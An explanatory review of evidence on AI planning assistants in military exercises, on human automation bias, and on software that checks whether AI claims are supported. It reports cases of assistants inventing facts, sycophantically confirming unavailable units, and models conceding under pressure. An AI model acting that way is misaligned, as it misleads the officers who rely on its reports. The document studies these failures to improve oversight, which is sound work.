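A tool can produce good plans without helping its user. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) measured both the quality of an AI assistant's plans and whether the assistant helped its users. Most of the researchers worked for CAE, which makes the simulator used in the study, and one worked for the UK's defense research laboratory. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, guarded a simulated industrial site against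 intruders, false alarms and other threats. Each did an easy run with 5 threats and a hard run with 14, both with and without the assistant.

In the hard runs, participants investigated 84 percent of the threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, a difference of about two threats. They resolved about 42 percent either way. Eye tracking showed that participants spent roughly a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, whose answers were dense text, and correspondingly less watching the simulation, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats.

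The design was stronger than most in this field because the researchers compared each participant's own results across runs and varied their order. But the participants were novices and the task was simple, so trained officers facing a more complicated problem might gain more from such a tool.

Price and colleagues read the assistant's logs and judged most of its suggestions credible, meaning that they seemed reasonable, but did not objectively assess its accuracy. They also found clear falsehoods. The assistant had only a general description of the site, yet it placed the main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water. At other times it correctly said that it lacked the information. When a participant asked about extra armed units, it confirmed that they were available, although its instructions listed only one.

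This assistant was also a chain of models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, a second turned the plan and incoming events into next steps, and a third answered questions using what the other two had written. The imaginary entrance filled a gap in the system's information, but the answer about extra armed units contradicted information the system had. Price and colleagues attributed that answer to language models' tendency to agree with users. Giving the last model in a chain access to the original documents would therefore remove only some of the errors.

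The first model also had the full list of threats before the run began, which a real headquarters would not have. The system sometimes revealed future events when participants asked. Some of its suggestions may therefore have seemed better informed than they would be in real use.

### Plausible answers at the Army War College

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has tested Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, in several exercises. In a week-long classified war game in May 2025, the staff asked Donovan for movement times. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that it guessed the times instead of calculating them and lacked the geographical reasoning needed to do so.

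Suppose a column of vehicles 15 kilometers long has to travel 120 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour. The first vehicle arrives after 4 hours and the last arrives half an hour later. A model could write "about four and a half hours" without doing this arithmetic, and the answer would be right but unsupported. Software can easily fix this by doing the calculation and showing it, but the contract for Donovan paid only for licenses and not for further development, so the fault remained.

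Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a second game, on July 18, 2025. A team asked Donovan, then running on GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this after 30 minutes, yet one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In another exercise that month, students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan, and Donovan didn't prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by its design, make the leaps of inference that command requires. One omission by one 2024 model is far too little to establish this, especially since the students missed Taiwan as well. Their evidence, which Wilcox and Metcalf describe as anecdotal, does show that a plausible first draft can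 shape the discussion that follows, and that an AI may not notice an omission its users have also missed.

For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave the college's oral examination to four more recent models: ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Eight faculty members, sitting in three panels, questioned the models by voice and graded them as they would grade students. All four passed, with Claude averaging an A and the others a B+. ChatGPT received at least one B− in a single category, which counts as unsatisfactory, so the passes refer to combined grades.

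The examiners graded the use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. None of these categories measures whether claims are supported, and the communication grade directly rewards polished writing, so a model could pass while making false statements. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused an Army concept with a joint one.

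The examiners knew that they were grading AI, and their standards varied. One gave grades averaging in the A range, then rated the models as below average to failing in a survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues found Claude's lead statistically significant, but their test treated nearly 60 category grades as separate observations when only eight people had awarded them, so the evidence is weaker than they reported. Even so, Claude may well have been the best of the four, since it led on every panel.

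Examiners learned more from follow-up questions than from the opening answers. When pressed, all four models conceded instead of defending their positions. Claude, for example, immediately agreed when an examiner challenged it about a planning error. Agreeing was correct if the examiner was right, so a future exam should challenge sound answers as often as faulty ones to test whether models concede only when they are wrong.

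### Whether a finished plan hides an unmade choice

A plan may leave out the most important decision even if all its factual claims are supported. Denzel (2026) argues this in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, drawing on his work as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan. A commander who can't achieve everything has to decide which objective comes first and which risks to accept. No document contains the answer, because it depends on the commander's judgment and responsibility. Models tend to produce plans with evenly weighted objectives and long task lists. These plans look complete, so a commander may approve one before anyone has decided what to sacrifice.

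Suppose a force has 40 missile interceptors and two ports to defend, and each port needs 30 to survive an attack. A balanced plan puts 20 at each, which leaves both too weak even if every number in the plan has a sound source. A reviewer can check the unstated judgment that 20 interceptors are enough and find it unsupported, but cannot learn from the sources which port to give up.

Denzel's evidence comes from experience, without a comparison group. His team used models, including Claude Sonnet, to describe the purpose of US Forces Japan. Each description was tidy but failed at a different point, usually by favoring one role over another. The planners compared the failures and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. In this case, AI text helped experienced people find the difficult choice. Denzel also reports seeing staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable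 substitute for a decision, but he doesn't report how often, and he acknowledges that the temptation predates AI.

Weist and Kepley address the same objection, without naming Denzel. They accept that orderly AI text could mask priorities that a human staff would have argued over. They reply that people will validate the output, learn to instruct the agents properly and keep the final say. They also expect staffs to use the time saved for harder questions.

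Their trial didn't test this reply. The two hours they report cover setting up the agents and generating the products, with no separate time for checking. They found that the AI brief lacked risk assessments, but they had a brief by 14 people to compare it with. A staff that used AI to avoid that work would have no second brief for comparison.

The missing risk assessments partly support Denzel, because a staff would normally use them to state which risks it proposes to accept. However, Weist and Kepley traced the omission to incomplete instructions, which they could correct. Denzel claims that better instructions cannot solve the problem, and this trial does not show whether that is true. Nobody recorded whether either brief set the necessary priorities.

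The other trials suggest that human validation works under some conditions. War College examiners caught false statements as they heard them, but they were specialists whose only task was to ask questions. The players using Donovan found the flaw in their plan half an hour late. Participants in the simulated site defense asked the assistant roughly one substantive question per run. In DASH-3, fewer than half of the human crews' plans were valid. Recognizing a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but the published results do not show whether those crews could have identified the AI's bad plans.

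A staff could do much more checking than Weist and Kepley reported and still save labor. If their two students had spent another three hours comparing the brief with the orders, they would have finished at about the same time as the 14, but with 10 person-hours instead of 70.

### What a trial of support would have to measure

Small trials at military schools are good at finding faults. A single game can show that players may defer to a flawed plan, and testing a chain of agents for an afternoon can show that the last agent lacks the orders. Such trials can't establish how often these problems occur or whether AI makes them more common. Even Scale AI, which has an interest in selling such systems, has described military experiments with AI in war games as weakly instrumented and short of comparative evidence.

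A Brazilian test came closer to measuring whether a system's statements were supported. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three fighter pilots rated a retrieval system from 1 to 5 on criteria that included whether its explanations used the retrieved text properly. Every pilot gave every model a 3 on one question, about the weaknesses of a formation called Fighting Wing. Since changing the model made no difference, the researchers suspected the retrieved text. Separating retrieval problems from writing problems in this way helps developers know what to fix. But three pilots' overall ratings can't show which sentences were supported.

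In a proper trial, the organizers would give the same orders to many staffs and randomly choose which ones use AI. They would plant difficulties in the documents, such as a condition hidden in an annex, an out-of-date entry, two conflicting reports and a question that no document answers. They would therefore know in advance what a careful brief should contain and where its writers should say they don't know.

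Afterwards, someone would put all the briefs into one format and remove signs of who or what had written them. Two graders with the full set of documents would independently mark each claim as supported at the strength stated, overstated, unsupported or contradicted, and publish how often they agreed. They would also list important omissions, since a brief could otherwise score well by leaving out everything difficult. The documents contain no correct answer for choices of priority, so graders could record whether the brief stated the choice and named what the commander would give up.

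The organizers would keep every draft, including what each agent passed to the next, so they could find the step where a condition disappeared. They would grade the briefs before and after human review and record how long the review took. Comparing the grades would show how many unsupported claims the reviewers caught and how many sound ones they removed by mistake.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of claims in ordinary briefs are unsupported, and AI with human review reduces this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, graders would need to check about 200 claims from each group. Claims in the same brief share authors and sources, so if one is unsupported, the others are more likely to be unsupported too. The trial would therefore need more than 200 claims per group, drawn from many briefs.

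## Experiments on the people who read and approve the drafts

Nobody has published a trial that grades briefs before and after human review. Palmieri and colleagues found no study of AI for open-source intelligence that tested whether the AI made decisions more accurate, better calibrated or faster. The available evidence comes from less direct experiments, in which researchers show people an AI system's answers, some of them wrong, and record whether people accept them.

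Most of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. This can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, such as when a reviewer approves a draft that wrongly says tanks can cross the bridge. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't mention it. If a draft leaves out the far bank of the river, the reviewer may never ask whether anyone has looked there.

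People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject output they had good reason to accept. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to errors by the Patriot missile system and a practice of defaulting to its automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

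### What readers can tell from the text alone

An officer who approves a draft without opening its sources can judge it only by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from the wording whether a model's answer is right. They recruited 301 people online in the United States for two sets of experiments. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

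In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they rated the right one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the explanations left out information the models had about their likely errors.

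The second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference too small to matter. An officer who asks a model to explain its conclusion more fully may therefore become more confident in it without being any better able to judge whether it is right.

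These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A military engineer reading about a bridge should do better. The models are also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and current models may express doubt differently.

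### Accepting answers that are easy to check

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the results of Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments at the Wharton School, with a total of 1,372 participants, using short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

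Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. Those who had it solved 71 percent when it was set to give the right answer, but only 32 percent when set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the problems and followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time.

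Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm, although it includes problems on which participants never opened the chatbot.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants' confidence ratings after each problem were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so most people who accepted a wrong answer probably did not notice the error. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that Shaw and Nave's participants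 relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments don't show this.

The miss rate is the share of wrong claims that a reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound claims that a reviewer flags. The table gives both rates for the participants who consulted the chatbot. A right answer from the chatbot that a participant did not follow counts as a false alarm.

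| Experiment | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 7% |
| Second, no time limit | 75% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 72% | 33% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 80% | 12% |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 58% | 8% |

Some of the false alarms under the time limit may be people who ran out of time before they could enter an answer.

### Failing to look for what is missing

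A reader can check every statement in a draft and still miss the fact that would overturn its conclusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment on a similar problem with 557 online participants. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence.

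Someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two learns little from 8-10-12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show that the guess is too narrow. When the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, only 6 percent of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points between the first and last guesses. When it instead presented random sequences of even numbers, 30 percent found the rule and average confidence fell by 57 points. The ordinary chatbot's sequences were valid examples of the rule, so checking them one at a time would not have exposed the problem.

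When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to give counterexamples to people's guesses, 14 percent found the rule. That was better than with the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly better than the 8 percent who found it when the chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Most people failed even with random sequences, and more people in that group quit before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected the comparison.

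Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to explain why confidence rises. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a ship is carrying weapons parts. The analyst asks a chatbot for details that fit this suspicion, and treats each one as twice as likely to turn up if the parts are aboard than if they are not. After three details, the analyst's odds have doubled three times to 8 to 4, or a 67 percent chance. But if the chatbot could have found three such details about almost any cargo ship, they are not evidence, even if each is true and correctly cited, and the chance is still 20 percent.

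Readers may also lose clues about the writer. A March 2026 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory warns that language models make people's writing and reasoning more alike, according to Defense One. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who helped write the paper, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". A section chief who knows that an analyst tends to overstate can allow for it when reading that analyst's own prose, but would find this harder if a model had drafted everything. Dehghani also suggested that models could discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. Defense One does not report any experiment with analysts that supports either point.

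### Experiments with a military task

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

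Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

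Half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The participants also had little basis for judging the advice. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 53 percent of the aircraft correctly on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart may be reasonable to follow an adviser, so these figures are better evidence of willingness to take advice than of bias.

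Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These percentages are low partly because they appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the comparison group followed it.

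Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to keep their original answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these trials their original answer must have already matched the advice. The published counts seem to include these cases as rejections.

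The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The cadets were better at the task, had more experience with AI and took the survey three years later, when chatbots were much more common. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they acknowledge they cannot prove that West Point's training caused it. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

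Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were students, and no comparable published experiment appears to cover serving officers or intelligence analysts. The closest professional group may be the Microsoft data analysts in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023). The analysts switched between checking the AI's procedure and checking the data, and their earlier experience affected how they understood its work. But they were reviewing calculations, which are easier to follow step by step than a written judgment about an enemy's intentions.

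### Which remedies have worked

A headquarters could require reviewers to write down their own conclusion before they see the model's. The aircraft experiments can't show whether this helps, because everyone in them had to answer before receiving advice. They followed wrong advice much less often than people in the Wharton experiments did, but the two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. In the Wharton experiments, for example, people chose when to ask for help, and the wrong answers were tempting. A proper test would randomly assign some reviewers to judge first, and measure how much of the time saved by AI this extra step took up.

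Changing how a model expresses uncertainty has better support. Steyvers and colleagues compared answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure", and found that people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then selected the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, but they had no way to get help when they doubted the model. A staff reviewer who doubts a claim can return the draft or ask for another source, so better wording might be more useful in a headquarters than in this experiment.

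The evidence on AI-use labels is mixed. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers at about the same rate whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. In the nine-country experiment, people were more willing to follow a human than an AI when the adviser had been tested extensively, but this preference reversed when the adviser was still being tested. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes work by Hadan and others on academic peer reviewers, who often misjudged whether a writer had used AI and gave papers less credit when they suspected AI use. A label would tell reviewers whether a writer had used AI, but they might then mark down sound claims along with unsupported ones.

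Descriptions of a tool's quality can mislead people too. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The cadets were trying to use relevant information, but the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. An officer could similarly trust a draft too much because it came from an approved tool.

Training may help, but these experiments did not test it directly. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, argues from experience that users need to know their subject well to catch a model's errors. He suggests optional courses with incentives such as promotion points, because many students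 doze through the usual compulsory hour. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a brief introduction to AI could even increase reliance on it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, and did not measure anyone before and after a course.

The largest improvement in the table came from combining rewards with feedback. In the third Wharton experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They had a miss rate of 58 percent, compared with 80 percent for the others. Their false alarm rate was also lower, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

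A headquarters could not easily copy this arrangement, because reviewers of intelligence reports may wait months to learn whether a judgment was right, if they ever do. Holding an officer responsible for a report also differs from paying for correct answers, since an officer who fears blame might reject sound conclusions or add needless caveats. None of these experiments tested the effect of accountability by itself.

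More time would probably help people solve a problem, but they may not use it to check the AI. In the second Wharton experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 47 to 33 percent, but it did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice. Even with no limit, those who consulted the chatbot accepted three quarters of its wrong answers. A commander who gives reviewers another hour may therefore need to specify what they should check.

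### The dispute over human review

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that having a person in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". When a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, she says, a person can't check them all to see whether the conclusion is wrong. In a separate commentary, the institute says automation bias will probably affect the people who are supposed to supervise the system.

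Defenders of human review answer that officers have always checked their subordinates' work and can learn to check a model's. Weist and Kepley used a version of this argument when they predicted that staffs would validate what their AI agents wrote. According to Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds.

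Checking 2,000 items at one minute each would take more than 33 hours, far more time than the AI saved, which supports Khlaaf's first point. The experiments did not test reviews of this size, but they support her concern about automation bias, since people accepted wrong answers they could have checked in seconds with simple arithmetic. Reducing the number of items would not solve that problem by itself.

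Defenders can point out that the cadets rarely followed wrong advice on the easier pictures, and that results improved with rewards and feedback. They can also reasonably ask for a comparison with ordinary staff work. War on the Rocks (2024) notes that human analysts already produce imprecise assessments because of their own biases, poor data and the volume of information. A reviewer who misses half the unsupported claims in an AI draft may miss as many in a human one.

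The comparison with subordinates has limits. A supervisor learns over months which analyst is careless, and can ask how the analyst reached a conclusion. A model's fluent explanation may raise the supervisor's confidence without revealing the error, as it did for Steyvers and colleagues' participants. Objecting to the model's answer is also a weak test, because models often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. A model can also produce drafts much faster than a subordinate, so the supervisor may have less time for each one.

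The strength of Khlaaf's objection depends on how many claims a decision rests on. It is weak in the Chinese ship case, where a reviewer mainly needed to trace one claim about the cargo. It is much stronger for a list of several hundred targets, where each could be wrong for a different reason and no single check covers every entry.

### How far the results apply to a headquarters

All these experiments tested whether people accept wrong answers, but an unsupported conclusion may be true. Participants also had no source documents to consult, and Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the answers to short factual questions. The results therefore apply best to an approving officer who reads only the finished draft, and much less to a reviewer who opens the patrol's message and compares it with the sentence about tanks.

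Reviewers in a headquarters have several advantages over participants in an online experiment. They know more about the subject, can ask colleagues and may be responsible for what happens next. Several people may also read the same draft, but an error plausible enough to fool one of them is likely to fool the others, and each may assume that someone else has checked the source.

The effect of time pressure on reviewers is harder to predict. A 30-second limit on a puzzle differs greatly from working overnight on a brief due at dawn. Fatigue and interruptions could make careful reading harder, but a staff can also divide up the work and concentrate on the most important claims. A former senior military official told Defense One that the demand for new targets grows as a conflict continues, so the pressure may be greatest when a staff is already tired. Defense One also found little evidence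 that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users, which would provide the information needed to settle the question.

Errors should also be rarer in a headquarters than in the Wharton experiments, where about half the chatbot's answers were wrong, but this could make each error harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a model makes 10 errors in 100 claims and reviewers catch half, 5 remain. If a better model makes only 2, but reviewers have grown used to it being right and catch one in ten, 1.8 remain. The commander still receives fewer errors, but almost entirely because the model is better, and the reviewers would be poorly prepared for a day when it performs badly.

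## Software that checks whether claims are supported

Software can compare every sentence of a draft with its sources in minutes, and it works equally well at any hour. It should find many errors. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), Vectara, a company that tests how faithfully language models summarize documents, measured hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent in October 2026 for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, 5.6 percent, so a staff can't count on the next model to remove the problem.

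Software can check a draft's claims by comparing them with source passages, asking the model the same question repeatedly, having a second model review the draft, or reading signals from inside the model that wrote it.

### Comparing each claim with the sources

The most common method goes back to tools such as FActScore, which Min and others published in 2023. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the bridge".
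2. A search program retrieves the source passages most likely to bear on each claim.
3. An entailment check tests whether a passage, taken as true, makes the claim true.
4. The software labels the claim supported, contradicted or not established.

With the patrol's message as the only source, the labels might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the message contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
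| Eleven loaded trucks crossed the bridge. | The same statement | Supported |
| The trucks were heading south. | "Heading north" | Contradicted |
| The bridge can carry tanks. | Nothing about tanks or load limits | Not established |

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a version that takes little compute. A language model extracts the claims, but a small classifier checks them. It compares each claim with passages of several lengths from the source, finds the passage that best supports the claim and the one that most contradicts it, and subtracts the contradiction score from the support score. If the patrol's message supports "heading north" at 0.9 but a later correction contradicts it at 0.8, the result is only 0.1, whereas a checker that looked only for support would have passed the claim.

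Splitting the draft can introduce errors. *ElementCheck* (2026) warns that splitting can remove context the later steps need. For example, a draft might correctly state that a bridge carries 80 tons if the east pier is sound. If the splitter drops the condition, the checker will flag a mistake that the draft doesn't contain. Splitters can also add information. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore, an earlier tool, sometimes produced claims containing information that the original text did not support.

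Many claims in a long report have no citation of their own because the writer gave the source earlier. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, traces such claims back to citations in earlier sentences or sections. Without that step, a checker could flag much of a staff estimate because its writers had cited each survey only once.

Some systems save computing time by measuring similarity instead of entailment. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for answers that combine several documents. For each document, the software multiplies the document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. It takes the highest product as the claim's score and removes claims that score below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using examples that a model had labeled.

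A high similarity score shows that a claim and a source concern the same subject, but not that the source supports the claim. "Tanks can cross the bridge" and "Tanks cannot cross the bridge" may both score as very similar to a message about trucks on that bridge. The problem is worse with intelligence reports. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that standard similarity measures gave unusually high scores on such reports because they share so much vocabulary. A similarity threshold that works on encyclopedia articles could therefore accept too many unsupported claims in a military headquarters.

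### What a checker's score means

Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a checker. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is right 90 percent of the time but catches no errors.

Researchers often use balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. A checker that passes every claim scores 50 percent.

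LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against a document, uses this measure. *GauntletScore* reports that the best system scored 76.45 percent on the leaderboard's summaries of CNN news articles, and the next best scored 70.1. The six systems with the highest averages across the whole leaderboard scored only 63.9 to 67.8 percent on these summaries, so a high overall average doesn't guarantee good results on a particular kind of text.

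A balanced accuracy of 76.45 percent means the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to about 47 percent. If the false alarm rate were 10 percent, the miss rate would be about 37 percent.

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that the most common mistake checkers made on LLM-AggreFact was relying on words shared by the claim and the passage, which affected 5.3 percent of all examples. A checker with this fault might accept a claim about tanks on the bridge because the passage mentions the bridge, the road and military vehicles. Failure to combine pieces of evidence affected another 4.6 percent. These tests mostly require a checker to find a passage that states the claim directly, so they are weak evidence of how well it would assess an inference.

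The answer keys contain mistakes too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that wrong labels and ambiguous examples could substantially change the ranking of checkers. A staff choosing between two products shouldn't pay much attention to a difference of one or two points.

### Asking the same question several times

Another kind of checker needs no source documents. It sends a model the same question several times, with settings that let the answers vary, and measures how much the answers disagree. Manakul and others introduced one version, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. Kuhn and others proposed semantic entropy the same year, and Farquhar and others developed it further in 2024.

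Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so that "80 tons" and "eighty tons" count as the same answer. Two answers belong in one group only if each entails the other, as *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, explains. "The bridge carries 80 tons" entails "the bridge carries 20 tons", but the reverse is false, so these answers go into separate groups. The software then computes

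entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is each group's share of the answers and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Some versions, including the one in OpenHalDet, give more weight to answers that the model considers more probable.

Suppose a planner's software asks ten times for the bridge's load limit. Six answers give 80 tons, three give 60 and one gives 40. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

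−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten different answers would have an entropy of about 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The software flags the answer if its entropy is above a chosen threshold.

If all ten answers give 80 tons, they form one group with p equal to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, even if the bridge would collapse under 40 tons. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, which can detect arbitrary errors but misses those that a model repeats consistently.

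The method also works on single claims within a longer text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 fresh answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy across those three groups. The maximum score is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. A false claim would still score zero if all 25 answers entailed it.

Recent results for these methods vary. *BEACON* (2026) measures how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer. Semantic entropy did so 60 percent of the time and the best variant of SelfCheckGPT 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A combination of 31 signals, including whether the answer survived a rewording of the question, reached 82 percent in its best run. *BEACON* compared its own system with approximations of a rival on its own benchmark, so the gap may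 be smaller elsewhere. *Self-Attention as Transport* describes semantic entropy as a strong detector across tasks.

Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, as *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) points out. Sampling ten answers for each of 40 claims in a draft would take 400 extra model calls.

### A second model as reviewer

Staff can also give the draft and its sources to another language model and ask which claims lack support. This needs little more than a prompt, and a general-purpose model can comment on reasoning as well as facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared 12 general models with a small model built for fact-checking. The leading general models ranked highest when the prompt contained a few worked examples. But leading models scored very low, and worse than smaller ones, on a separate set of claims that were ambiguous, as many military judgments are.

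Judging an argument is harder still. *ConQRet* (2024) compared models' ratings of argument quality with experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.50, depending on how the task was set up, while non-experts recruited online scored 0.43. Current models may well do better, but the non-experts' score shows how little people themselves agree about argument quality.

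Experts also struggle to check long research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which specialists with doctoral-level knowledge judged claims from such reports without assistance. They were right on only 60.8 percent of a hidden set of claims whose correct labels the researchers had established.

Huang then required the checking program to submit evidence whenever it disagreed with an existing label, and an expert decided which was correct. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy had risen to 90.9 percent. They were much better at settling a specific dispute with evidence in front of them than at labeling claims from scratch. A headquarters could therefore require its software to attach the relevant passage to every flag, so that an officer can check the flag against it before accepting or rejecting it. The program built for the study also outperformed existing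 checkers on the new test, although its developers had used the same process to create both the program and the test.

### Signals inside the model

As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can use these numbers to build a probe, a small program that estimates the probability that an answer is wrong. They collect the numbers for many answers already marked right or wrong, then find a weight for each position in the list. The probe scores a new answer by multiplying each number by its weight, adding the results and converting the total into a probability. This takes little computing because the model has to answer only once.

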